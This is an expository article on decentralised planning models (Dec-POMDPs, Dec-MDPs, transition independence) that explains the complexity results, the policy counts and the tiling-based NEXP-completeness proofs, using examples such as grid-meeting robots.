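# Dec-POMDPs and decentralised MDPs with independent transitions: how what each agent can act on changes the difficulty of planning

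## The models, the kinds of policy and the complexity classes

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models a team of agents that share one goal but observe different things. The agents act at the same time, and the team receives a reward that depends on what all of them do. The model fits robot teams, sensor networks, power grids and communication networks. Planning for such a team means computing a rule of behaviour for every agent in advance, from a complete description of the problem, to maximise the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Once the agents start to act, each has only its own observations to go on.

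The difficulty of planning depends on the information structure, which specifies what each agent knows at each moment and can therefore base its action on. When every agent sees the state of the whole system, standard methods find the best plan in polynomial time. When each agent acts on the sequence of its own past observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. In problems where the agents affect one another only through the reward, each agent needs to know nothing beyond its own current local state, and planning is NP-complete.

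### Two robots on a grid

Two robots must meet on a square grid. At each step, each robot either stays where it is or tries to move north, south, east or west. A move may fail, leaving the robot in its old cell. Each robot senses its own position but cannot see the other or send it messages, and the robots do not block each other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) uses this task as its running example. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) traces it to the practical problem of controlling several rovers exploring Mars.

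The global state is the pair of robot positions, so a 3 × 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 global states. A robot's own position is its local state. Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 for every step that the robots spend in the same cell. The planner has to find a rule for each robot so that they meet early and stay together, although neither robot ever learns whether they have met. They cannot learn this from the reward, because in these models it usually only defines the objective and the agents do not observe it while they act.

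Agreeing beforehand on the middle cell is an obvious and sensible plan for this task. But the complexity results concern the worst case over a class of problems, and that class includes reward functions for which no such agreement is obvious.

### From one agent to several

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the model with one agent and no hidden information. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a table P(s′ | s, a) with the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R, and a horizon T, the number of decisions. The agent sees the state before each choice. Given the present state, the past does not help predict the future, so the policy can be a table with one action for each state and step. The table must include the step because the best action can depend on how many decisions remain. For example, a robot with one decision left gains nothing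 by heading for a cell four moves away.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not observe the state directly. After each action it receives an observation from a set Ω, with a probability that depends on the action and on the states before and after it, and it must choose its next action based on its observations so far. The agent can use its history to calculate the probability of each state. This distribution, called its belief, is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that allows decisions as good as those based on the whole past.

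Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to teams. For two agents, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩ with these parts:

- S, a finite set of states, with a known initial state s⁰;
- A₁ and A₂, the finite sets of actions of agents 1 and 2;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the system moves from s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
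- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the single reward that the team receives for that step;
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the finite sets of observations that the agents can receive;
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ after that step;
- T, the horizon.

With more agents the tuple simply gets longer. Setting the number of agents to one gives back the POMDP.

An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot normally compress its history into an estimate of the system's state, as a lone agent in a POMDP can. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) explains that this is because the state depends on the behaviour of all the agents. Even a correct probability for every state would omit information the agent needs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that to predict what happens next, an agent has to predict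 its teammate's next action, which depends on the teammate's history, and the agent has never seen that history.

A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' current observations, put together, determine the state. An individual agent may not know the state, unlike the agent in an MDP. In the grid task, each robot knows only one of the two positions, but the pair of observations gives the full state. The task is a Dec-MDP only because the state consists of nothing but the two positions. If the state also included a terrain feature that affects movement and that neither robot can sense, the task would be a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP.

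### Independence and observability

The class of problems with the lower complexity needs the state to split into one part per agent, S = S₁ × S₂, with s₁ the local state of agent 1 and s₂ that of agent 2. A problem has independent transitions if each agent's next local state depends only on its own local state and its own action:

P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

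It has independent observations if what each agent observes likewise depends only on its own part of the system:

O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) = O₁(o₁ | s₁, a₁, s₁′) · O₂(o₂ | s₂, a₂, s₂′).

The grid task satisfies both equations, but Goldman and Zilberstein show that small changes can violate them. If two rovers can push the same movable obstacle from opposite sides, where each ends up depends on what the other does, so the transitions are no longer independent. If each rover has a flashlight, what one sees may depend on whether the other's light is on, so the observations are no longer independent. Less obviously, a robot in a cell with room for only one robot learns that its partner is somewhere else without seeing it or receiving a message.

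Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, let the state include one more component, S₀, for external features such as the weather or the time of day. These features may affect the agents, who may observe them but cannot influence them. Each agent's local state then includes S₀. Goldman and Zilberstein leave such features out of their analysis, apart from deterministic ones such as a clock, because shared knowledge of the weather creates a kind of dependence between the agents. For example, two robots can agree to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it does not, and so coordinate on new information without exchanging a message.

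Neither equation includes the reward, which is the remaining source of difficulty for the team. Becker and colleagues define a problem as reward independent if the total reward is a function f(R₁, …, Rₙ) of local rewards, each of which depends on one agent's local states and action, and if improving any local reward never lowers the total. A plain sum is an example. A Dec-MDP that has this property in addition to the others splits into n MDPs that the planner can solve separately. The grid task and the Mars rover problem of Becker and colleagues are not reward independent. In the grid task, a reward for standing in the same cell cannot be computed from two scores that each depend on one robot. In the rover problem, two rovers that run the same experiment at a site on the border between their areas may produce redundant data, which is worth less than the sum of the experiments' separate values.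 Two photographs of one site from different angles may be worth more than the sum of their separate values, because together they allow a three-dimensional model.

Three notions of observability need to be kept apart, and for two agents each one amounts to the existence of a mapping:

- Full observability: each agent's observation determines the global state, so there is a mapping Fᵢ from Ωᵢ to S for every agent i.
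- Joint full observability: the observations together determine the global state, so there is a mapping J from Ω₁ × Ω₂ to S. This is the condition that defines a Dec-MDP.
- Local full observability: each agent's observation determines its own local state, so there is a mapping Lᵢ from Ωᵢ to Sᵢ for every agent i.

If the local states make up the whole state, local full observability implies joint full observability, because the agents can combine their local states to recover the whole state. The converse fails. For example, if each of two robots receives the other's position instead of its own, the two observations together determine the state, but neither robot knows where it is. This example necessarily violates independence of observations, because Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and independent observations is always locally fully observable.

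Changing the sensors can move a task from one model to another. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) has a version of the meeting task on a 2 × 2 grid, with 16 states and five actions per robot, in which each robot senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right. A robot can therefore work out its column but not its row. The robots still do not interfere with each other, but the task no longer has joint full observability, so it is a Dec-POMDP and not a Dec-MDP. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) also uses this task as a test problem and credits it to Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein.

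### Four kinds of policy

A policy maps information to actions, so each information structure has its own kind of policy. Four kinds matter for the complexity results. The last column of the table gives their sizes for two robots on a 3 × 3 grid with five decisions.

| Kind of policy | What the action depends on | What the agents need while acting | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-history policy | One agent's sequence of past observations | Memory of their own observations | 7,381 entries per robot, 5 actions each |
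| Local-state policy | One agent's current local state and the time step | Sight of their own local state | 37 entries per robot, 5 actions each |
| Shared-history policy | All agents' pooled observation histories | Immediate sharing of every observation | 43,584,805 entries for the team, 25 joint actions each |
| Global-state policy | The current state of the whole system and the time step | Sight of the whole state, directly or through sharing | 325 entries for the team, 25 joint actions each |

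A joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is a list of individual policies, one per agent, each of which takes only that agent's own history as input. A policy that takes the joint history as input is a shared-history policy, and the agents can carry it out only if every observation reaches every agent before the next action. The team then acts as a single agent, and the problem is an ordinary POMDP whose observations are the tuples (o₁, …, oₙ). In a Dec-MDP with the same sharing, the latest tuple determines the state, so the team can forget earlier observations and use a global-state policy. The resulting model, in which all agents have the same complete view, is a multiagent MDP. Becker and colleagues remark that treating a problem with separate views as a multiagent MDP assumes that the agents tell each other everything at every step at no cost.

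A one-step example from Garrido-Merchán shows how much a team can lose when its members cannot share observations. Two rescuers face two doors, and a victim is equally likely to be behind either. Each rescuer gets a signal, unseen by the other, that points to the victim's door 80% of the time, and then chooses a door. The team scores 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a separate penalty if they choose different doors. If the rescuers share their signals, they can always enter the same door, following the signals when these agree and picking a fixed door when they do not, for an expected score of 6.0. If they cannot share and the penalty is −2, both do best to follow their own signals, for an expected 5.36. If the penalty is −20, following the signals yields −0.4, and the best pair of rules is for both to ignore their signals and always enter the same fixed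 door, which yields 0. They cannot use a plan made for the shared version, because it requires each rescuer to know both signals. The example is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP, because the two signals together do not determine where the victim is. Even after two "left" signals, the probability that the victim is behind the left door is about 0.94.

### Counting the policies

In the grid example the planner knows where both robots start. At its first decision a robot has observed nothing new, so its own-history policy needs one entry. Before the second decision it has observed one position, for which the count allows any of the nine cells. Before the third it has observed a sequence of two positions, with 81 possibilities, and then come 729 and 6,561. An own-history policy therefore has

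1 + 9 + 81 + 729 + 6,561 = 7,381

entries. Each entry holds one of five actions, so one robot has 5^7,381 such policies, a number with more than 5,000 digits. A local-state policy needs one entry for the known start and nine for each of the four later decisions, 37 in all. A sixth decision would add 59,049 entries to the own-history policy and nine to the local-state policy.

The count covers histories of observations and leaves out the robot's own past actions, which add no information under a deterministic policy. As *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes, such a policy outputs one action for each history, so a robot that remembers its observations can work out what it did. Including actions only makes the table larger. With two actions, two observations and three decisions, there are 21 histories of actions and observations but seven of observations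 alone. Considering only deterministic policies does not lower the best achievable value, because the value of a randomised joint policy is an average over deterministic ones, and at least one of those is as good as the average.

The figure of 7,381 includes sequences that cannot occur, such as a jump from one corner to the opposite one. Leaving them out makes the tables much smaller. For a robot that starts in a corner and moves at most one cell per step, 213 histories are possible, compared with 27 combinations of cell and time step. The number of possible histories still grows by a factor of nearly four with each further decision, while the local-state table grows by at most nine entries.

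In general, Goldman and Zilberstein put the number of own-history policies of agent i at |Aᵢ| raised to the power |Ωᵢ|^T, and the number of its local-state policies at |Aᵢ| raised to the power |Sᵢ|·T. Both formulas overestimate when the start is known. In the grid example they give exponents of 59,049 and 45, where the count above gave 7,381 and 37. The horizon T only multiplies the exponent for local-state policies, but for own-history policies it is in the exponent of an exponent, so their number grows very quickly even in small problems. Two agents, each with two actions and two observations, have (2⁷)² = 16,384 joint policies over three decisions and (2¹⁵)², more than a billion, over four.

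A global-state policy has one entry for the known initial state and 81 for each of the four later decisions, which makes 325, and each entry holds one of the 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions. There are thus 25^325 global-state policies, roughly 10^454. Pairs of local-state policies number only 5^74, roughly 5 × 10^51. Judged by the number of candidates, finding the best global-state policy ought to be by far the harder task. It is the easy one. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last decision and computes, for each state s and step t, the best total reward that the team can still expect:

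V_t(s) = max over (a₁, a₂) of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · [R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′)],

where the value after the last step is zero. For each of the 325 entries the procedure tries 25 joint actions, and for each of these it sums over at most 81 next states. That is 325 × 25 × 81 = 658,125 elementary steps, a trivial amount of work for a computer, and it yields the best of the 10^454 policies.

The method works because the planner can optimise the choice in each global state separately. What the team does in one global state at step 3 does not affect what it should do in another at the same step. Local-state policies lack this property. Suppose robot 1 is in the middle cell at step 3. A global-state policy can send it east if robot 2 is to the east and west if robot 2 is to the west, because these are different entries. A local-state policy has a single entry for "middle cell, step 3", so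 robot 1 must take the same action wherever robot 2 is. The best action depends on how likely robot 2 is to be in each cell. Those probabilities depend on robot 2's table, and the best entries in that table depend in turn on robot 1's, so the planner cannot optimise any entry separately.

### The decision problem and the complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies questions with a yes-or-no answer, so an optimisation problem must first be restated as one. Bernstein and colleagues do this by adding a number K to the description of the Dec-POMDP and asking whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least K. Anyone who knows the optimal value can answer this for any K by comparing the two, so finding the optimum is at least as hard as answering the question.

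Running time is measured relative to the length of the input, which here is the written-out tables. For the two robots, the transition table has 81 × 25 × 81 = 164,025 entries. With more agents, the size of the tables becomes the obstacle, since ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. An algorithm for global-state policies that is polynomial in the size of the tables can therefore be exponential in the number of agents.

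Four classes of problem matter most.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right guess. A standard example is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true. Trying one assignment is quick, but there are exponentially many.
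- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential limits: the guess may be exponentially long, and so may the time for checking it.

Problem A reduces to problem B if an efficient procedure can turn any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The sizes of the policies suggest which classes the planning problems belong to. Writing down a guessed pair of local-state policies takes space polynomial in the numbers of local states and steps, whereas writing down an own-history policy takes exponential space.

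The classes sit inside one another, with EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, as a fifth member of the chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP.

Only some of the classes in this chain are known to differ. P has been proved different from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, so it holds unconditionally that no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. NP and NEXP have also been proved different, so going from NEXP-complete to NP-complete is a real drop in difficulty.

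Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from both NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved either. NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms only if these beliefs are correct. Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported proofs of an algebraic analogue that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the relation between P and PSPACE as one of the central questions of the field. EXP and NEXP are also only conjectured to differ, and Bernstein and colleagues need that conjecture for their further claim that planning for a Dec-POMDP takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

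The evidence that planning is hard is therefore stronger for some teams than for others. The threshold question is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, so the hardness for a team that pools its observations depends on an unproved separation between complexity classes. No such assumption is needed when each agent acts only on its own history, even with just two agents whose observations jointly determine the state.

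For these classifications, Bernstein and colleagues require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states. The grid example meets this condition, with five decisions and 81 states. The upper bounds rely on the condition because a number written in binary can be exponentially larger than its number of digits. Without some such limit, a short input could specify an exponentially long run, and an own-history policy for that run might be too long to guess even in exponential time. The hardness results do not need the condition, because a problem that is hard with short horizons is at least as hard when longer ones are allowed.

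## Proofs that planning over own histories is NEXP-complete

Proving that the threshold question for Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete requires showing that it belongs to NEXP and that every problem in NEXP reduces to it. In the 1980s Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had proved only that decentralised control of an MDP is NP-hard, leaving open how much harder it might be. Bernstein and colleagues answered this in two papers with the same title, published in 2000 and 2002.

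### Guessing and evaluating a joint policy

For the upper bound, the machine first guesses a joint policy. The horizon is smaller than the number of states, so every history is shorter than |S|. Each agent therefore has at most exponentially many histories, and the machine can write down an action for each in exponential time.

It then computes the value of its guess. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the two agents' policies, and let P_δ(h₁, h₂, q) be the probability that agent 1 sees the history h₁, agent 2 sees the history h₂, and the system ends up in state q. One more step, with observations o₁ and o₂, gives

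P_δ(h₁o₁, h₂o₂, s′) = Σ_q P_δ(h₁, h₂, q) · P(s′ | q, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂)) · O(o₁, o₂ | q, δ₁(h₁), δ₂(h₂), s′).

The machine multiplies each P_δ(h₁, h₂, q) by the expected reward of the next step and adds up the products over all pairs of histories and all states. The sum is the expected total reward, and the machine answers "yes" if the sum is at least K.

The size of the guess and the time to evaluate it both grow exponentially with the horizon, which NEXP permits. A real computer cannot guess, however, and exhaustive search generally takes doubly exponential time. For the two robots with five decisions, it would have to evaluate 5^14,762 joint policies.

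### The tiling problem

Bernstein and colleagues prove the lower bound by translating the tiling problem, which was already known to be NEXP-complete, into a planning problem. The input to the tiling problem is a number n, a list of tile types numbered from 0, a set H of pairs of types that may lie next to each other from left to right, and a set V of pairs that may lie one above the other. A tiling assigns a type to every cell of an n × n board. It is consistent if the corner cell (0, 0) has type 0 and all neighbouring tiles obey H and V. The problem is to decide whether a consistent tiling exists.

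The problem's difficulty depends on the input giving n in binary. The number 1,024 takes 11 binary digits, but a board of that width has 1,048,576 cells, and adding ten more digits multiplies the number of cells by about a million. Writing down a tiling can therefore take exponentially more space than writing down the input. If the input had to contain n tally marks, a tiling would be only polynomially longer than the input, and the problem would be in NP.

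Tiles can also represent a computation. Each row of the board holds the contents of a computer's memory one step after the previous row, and V permits only legal steps. An exponentially large board can hold an exponentially long computation, and the free choice of tiles represents the guess.

### Two agents and one board

The reduction turns a tiling problem into a Dec-POMDP in which two agents can reach an expected total reward of 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists. Each agent observes one of two randomly picked cells and names a tile type for it, without knowing the other agent's cell or answer. The team receives −1 if the two answers could not both come from one consistent tiling, and 0 otherwise.

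Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, explain why the reduction cannot use the obvious design, which has a separate state for every pair of cells. That design needs n⁴ states, or about 1.1 trillion for n = 1,024. The reduction must run in time polynomial in the number of digits of n, so it would not have time to list them all.

In their 2000 construction, Bernstein and colleagues solve this by revealing the cells one bit at a time. The cells are (i₁, j₁) and (i₂, j₂), where i is the column and j the row, and n is assumed to be a power of two. At each of the first 4 log₂ n steps, the process flips a coin to determine one bit. It starts with the lowest bits of i₁ and i₂, alternates between the two numbers up to their highest bits, and then does the same for j₁ and j₂. Agent 1 observes only the bits of i₁ and j₁, and agent 2 only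 those of i₂ and j₂. Each agent has only one available action until it chooses a tile.

The state does not record the cells. It has six components:

- the last bit chosen;
- the number of bits chosen so far;
- whether the two cells are the same;
- whether the first cell is the corner (0, 0);
- whether the first cell is directly to the left of the second;
- whether the first cell is directly above the second.

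The last four components can be updated without storing the numbers. Checking equality only requires comparing each bit of the first cell with the corresponding bit of the second and recording whether any pair has differed. Checking that i₂ = i₁ + 1 works like adding one with a carry. Starting from the lowest bit, some number of ones in i₁ become zeros in i₂, then a zero becomes a one, and all remaining bits agree. For example, with i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 4, the bit pairs are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The state only needs to record how far this pattern has progressed. The total number of states is polynomial in the number of digits of n.

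The state does not contain the cells, so each agent has to remember its own. When an agent chooses a tile, its latest observation contains at most one bit about its cell, and only its history identifies the cell. For n = 1,024, the agent has received 20 bits by then, so it can have any of 1,048,576 histories, one for each cell of the board. An own-history policy assigns a tile to each of these histories, so it is a complete tiling, and a joint policy is a pair of tilings.

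After the agents have chosen types t₁ and t₂, four conditions determine the reward:

1. If the cells are the same, t₁ must equal t₂.
2. If the first cell is the corner, t₁ must be type 0.
3. If the first cell is directly to the left of the second, the pair (t₁, t₂) must be in H.
4. If the first cell is directly above the second, the pair (t₁, t₂) must be in V.

### A board with four cells

The smallest interesting board has n = 2. Suppose it has two tile types, 0 and 1, and both H and V contain the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so neighbours must differ. The only consistent tiling is a checkerboard, with type 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and type 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

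Each coordinate has one bit, so the process makes four coin flips. If they come out as 0, 1, 0, 0, then i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1, j₁ = 0 and j₂ = 0. Agent 1 has seen 0 and 0, which means the top left cell, and agent 2 has seen 1 and 0, which means the top right. The state records that the first cell is the corner and lies directly to the left of the second. If both agents follow the checkerboard, they answer 0 and 1, which satisfies conditions 2 and 3, and the reward is 0. The checkerboard satisfies the conditions for all 16 equally likely pairs of cells, so the value of this joint policy is 0.

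If we remove (1, 0) from V, a tile of type 1 may no longer lie above one of type 0. The corner must still have type 0, so its right-hand neighbour must have type 1. No type may lie below that neighbour, so no consistent tiling exists. If both agents keep using the checkerboard, they fail only when agent 1 has the top right cell and agent 2 the bottom right. Their value is −1/16, and no other pair of policies does better.

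The agents could avoid even that loss if they shared their observations. If one had the top right cell and the other the bottom right, they could answer 0 and 1, which V permits. If both had the top right cell, they could both answer 1. Their answer for a cell could depend on the other agent's cell, so their value would be 0 although no tiling exists. But each agent sees only its own history, so agent 1 must give the same answer for the top right cell whichever cell agent 2 has.

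The same reasoning proves the reduction correct for every board. If a consistent tiling exists, both agents can follow it and never incur the penalty. Conversely, suppose a joint policy has value 0. No reward is positive, so the policy must satisfy all four conditions for every pair of cells the process can pick. The first condition makes the two agents' tilings identical, and the other three make this common tiling consistent. The difficulty of finding the tiling does not affect the proof, because the threshold problem is only to decide whether a policy with value 0 exists.

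### Two agents in a Dec-MDP

In this construction neither agent observes how the two cells are related, so the problem is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. To cover Dec-MDPs, the 2000 paper adds a third agent that observes the entire state but has only one action and no effect on transitions or rewards. The three observations together determine the state, but the two agents that choose tiles know no more than before. Joint full observability alone does not make planning easier, because the agents must still act without combining their observations.

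With this trick, Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that planning is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents and for Dec-MDPs with three or more. For two-agent Dec-MDPs, they showed only that planning is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP. They thought the problem might be easier for two agents who jointly observe the state than for three.

The paper of 2002 ruled that out. Bernstein and colleagues had to overcome an obstacle that the passive third agent had removed: with two agents, at least one of those choosing tiles must see each part of the state. If the state already showed how the cells were related, that agent could adapt its answer to the condition about to apply, as the agents with shared observations did on the small board. The new construction therefore asks for the tiles first and determines the relation afterwards, from the agents' own reports of their cells. It has five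 phases:

- Select: the process picks one bit position for each agent at random, together with the value that this bit of the agent's cell will have. Each agent sees the bit selected for the other agent but not the one selected for itself.
- Generate: each agent receives its cell bit by bit, and the state retains only the selected bits.
- Query: each agent chooses a tile. The state records both choices, and each agent sees only its own.
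- Echo: the agents repeat their cells bit by bit, and the state records how the repeated cells are related, in view of both agents. If an agent gets its selected bit wrong, the team receives −1.
- Test: the team receives −1 if the recorded tiles break a rule that applies to the repeated cells.

At every step, each part of the state is visible to at least one agent, so this is a Dec-MDP. The horizon is 4 log₂ n + 4, or 12 steps on a 4 × 4 board.

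In an example run on such a board, agent 1 receives the bits 1, 0, 1, 0. The lowest bit comes first, so the first two bits give column 1 and the last two give row 1. Agent 2 receives 0, 1, 1, 0, which means column 2 and row 1. Agent 1 chooses type 0 and agent 2 chooses type 1. In the echo phase, both repeat their bits correctly, though the process checks only the third bit from agent 1 and the second from agent 2. The state records that the first cell is directly left of the second, and H permits the pair (0, 1). The total reward is 0.

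An agent cannot safely escape the rules by misreporting its cell, because it does not know which of its bits the process will check, and any false bit risks a penalty. Since no reward is positive, any such risk makes the expected total negative, so a policy with value 0 must repeat every bit correctly.

The agents must also use a common tiling. The proof of this is less direct than in the 2000 construction because each agent now knows one bit of the other's cell. In the example run, agent 1 knows that the second bit of agent 2's cell is 1. Its own second bit is 0, so the cells must differ. Agent 2 knows that the third bit of agent 1's cell is 1, which matches its own, so it can't rule out that the cells are the same. Bernstein and colleagues call a query like agent 2's "dangerous". To be sure of obeying the rule for equal cells, both agents must answer dangerous queries from a single tiling.

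It remains to show that this common tiling obeys H and V. Neighbouring cells lie in the same row or column, so their binary descriptions share at least one bit. The process may select a shared bit for both agents, making both queries dangerous, and both answers then come from the common tiling. If that tiling broke a rule anywhere, the team would risk a penalty. A policy therefore has value 0 only if the tiling is consistent, as in the simpler construction, and planning is also NEXP-complete for Dec-MDPs with two agents.

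### Approximate plans and unlimited horizons

The tiling reduction excludes only extremely precise guarantees that a joint policy is nearly optimal. In the construction of 2000, each pair of cells has probability 1/n⁴, so without a consistent tiling every joint policy has a value of at most −1/n⁴. A planner that always came within less than 1/n⁴ of the optimum, and reported the value of its policy, would answer the tiling question. For n = 2²⁰ and rewards of 0 or −1, this means an accuracy of about 10⁻²⁴, so the argument does not apply to a planner that allows an error of one per cent.

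Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that finding an ε-optimal joint policy over own histories, one whose value is at most ε below the optimum, is also NEXP-hard. This can hold only when ε is small relative to the range of possible total rewards, since every policy is ε-optimal once ε exceeds that range.

They represent the team as a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions several provers. Like the agents in a Dec-POMDP, the provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the questioning. Two-prover protocols can decide exactly the problems in NEXP, and the provers can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability but of a false one only with low probability. Proving that coarse approximation is hard requires a wide gap of this kind, and the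 tiling reduction provides a gap of only 1/n⁴.

Hardness of approximation applies only to methods that guarantee a near-optimal result on every problem. Some of the methods available when Bernstein and colleagues wrote gave no such guarantee. They adjusted the parameters of the agents' policies by gradient ascent, which can at best guarantee a local optimum, meaning a joint policy that no small adjustment improves but that may be far from the best one.

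With an infinite horizon, the threshold question becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for POMDPs in 1999, under several definitions of long-run reward. The result extends to Dec-POMDPs because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, and to two-agent Dec-MDPs because one can add a passive second agent that observes the state. Approximation is still possible in principle if rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step. A planner can then solve a finite problem that stops once the remaining rewards hardly matter.

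### From complexity class to running time

The proof that no polynomial-time planner exists uses the time hierarchy theorem, by which a computer with exponential time can solve problems that no computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that the worst case takes more than exponential time also needs the assumption that EXP differs from NEXP. This assumption does not imply that every exact algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, although Seuken and Zilberstein conclude this from it. For an input of length m, exponential time means 2^(m^k) for some constant k. A running time of 2^(m^(log m)) eventually exceeds all of these but stays far below the doubly exponential 2^(2^m). Exhaustive search takes doubly exponential time, but the proofs do not show whether every exact method must.

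The conclusion that Dec-POMDPs are not just POMDPs in another form also rests on an assumption. If an efficient procedure could convert every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP of polynomial size, then PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would all be the same class, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Few researchers expect that, but nobody has ruled it out. Exact conversions exist, but the resulting POMDP is exponentially larger.

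None of these worst-case results shows that a particular planning problem is hard, and some Dec-POMDPs are easy even when their policy tables are enormous. Under the checkerboard rules with n = 1,024, for example, the table for the tile choice has more than a million entries per agent, yet a simple rule fills it by placing type 0 where the lowest bits of the column and row match and type 1 where they differ. An agent that keeps count of the steps can follow this rule with a single bit of memory. The reduction proves hardness because the tile rules can also encode arbitrary exponentially long computations, which may have no such shortcut. A robot team's task may not involve such computations.

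Allen and Zilberstein stress this limit in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, even though they extend the hardness results by proving that several restricted models remain NEXP-complete. They point out that specialised methods solve interesting instances of those models in reasonable time. They call average-case difficulty a vital open problem that may be impossible to settle, because it is often unclear what an average planning problem would be.

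## Proofs for agents that all see the global state or the joint history

The tiling reduction works only because each agent answers from its own history. If all agents read the same input before every action, the team can do whatever a single decision-maker with that input could do. Let X be the set of possible inputs, for example all pairs of a global state and a time step, and let π be a deterministic policy that assigns a joint action (a₁, a₂) to each x in X. Both agents know x, so each can look up π(x). Agent 1 plays a₁ and agent 2 plays a₂, so together they play π(x). Planning is then a single-agent problem whose actions are the joint actions.

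The agents must also agree on which optimal policy to follow. Suppose the two robots stand in neighbouring cells, robot 1 to the west of robot 2, with one decision left, and a move succeeds 80% of the time. The best joint actions are for robot 1 to move east while robot 2 stays, or for robot 2 to move west while robot 1 stays. Under either plan, they meet with probability 0.8. If each robot follows the plan in which it moves, they meet only when exactly one move fails, which has probability 0.32. If each follows the plan in which it stays, they do not meet. The robots can avoid this mismatch by ranking the joint actions in a fixed order beforehand and each doing its part of the first optimal one. The policy has to be deterministic for a similar reason. If each robot tossed a private coin to choose between the two plans, they would meet with probability 0.48.

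### When every agent sees the state

If the common input is the global state, the model is the multiagent MDP, which Craig Boutilier formulated in 1996. If the agents depend on messages to learn the state, their inputs can differ when sending messages reduces the reward or when messages arrive late, and the argument above then no longer applies.

The backward recursion for global-state policies, known as the Bellman recursion, rests on one exchange of a maximum and a sum. Let V_t^π(s) be the expected reward from step t onwards if the state is s and the team follows π. After a joint action a in state s, the best that the team can still expect, apart from the immediate reward, is the left-hand side of

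max over π of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}^π(s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [max over π of V_{t+1}^π(s′)].

The right-hand side is never smaller than the left because it allows a different policy for each next state, while the left-hand side uses one policy for all of them. The two sides are equal for global-state policies because the table has a separate entry for every state and step. Working backwards from the last step, the planner can fill each entry with an action that is best from there on, regardless of how the team reached that state. The finished table then attains all the maxima at once.

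With local-state policies the exchange fails, because robot 1's policy has only one entry for its own cell, wherever robot 2 is. If one decision is left and robot 2 is equally likely to have broken down in the cell to the east or the cell to the west, robot 1 meets it with probability 0.4. The right-hand side of the equation is still 0.8, but no local-state policy achieves it.

The recursion takes about T · |S|² · |A₁| · |A₂| steps. This is polynomial in the size of the tables if the horizon is smaller than the number of states, so the threshold question is in P. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that it is also P-complete. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the single-agent MDP is P-complete, and adding a second agent with only one action turns any such MDP into a team problem with the same answer.

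### When the agents share their histories but the state is hidden

If the common input is the joint history, the team faces a POMDP with joint actions a = (a₁, a₂) and joint observations o = (o₁, o₂). Each agent needs to know what its partner did, but it can work this out from the common policy and the common history. All agents can therefore maintain the same belief b and update it by Bayes' rule:

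b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) · O(o | s, a, s′) / Pr(o | b, a).

The Bellman recursion now runs over beliefs. With r(b, a) for the expected immediate reward and b′ for the updated belief, it is

V_t(b) = max over a of { r(b, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · V_{t+1}(b′) }.

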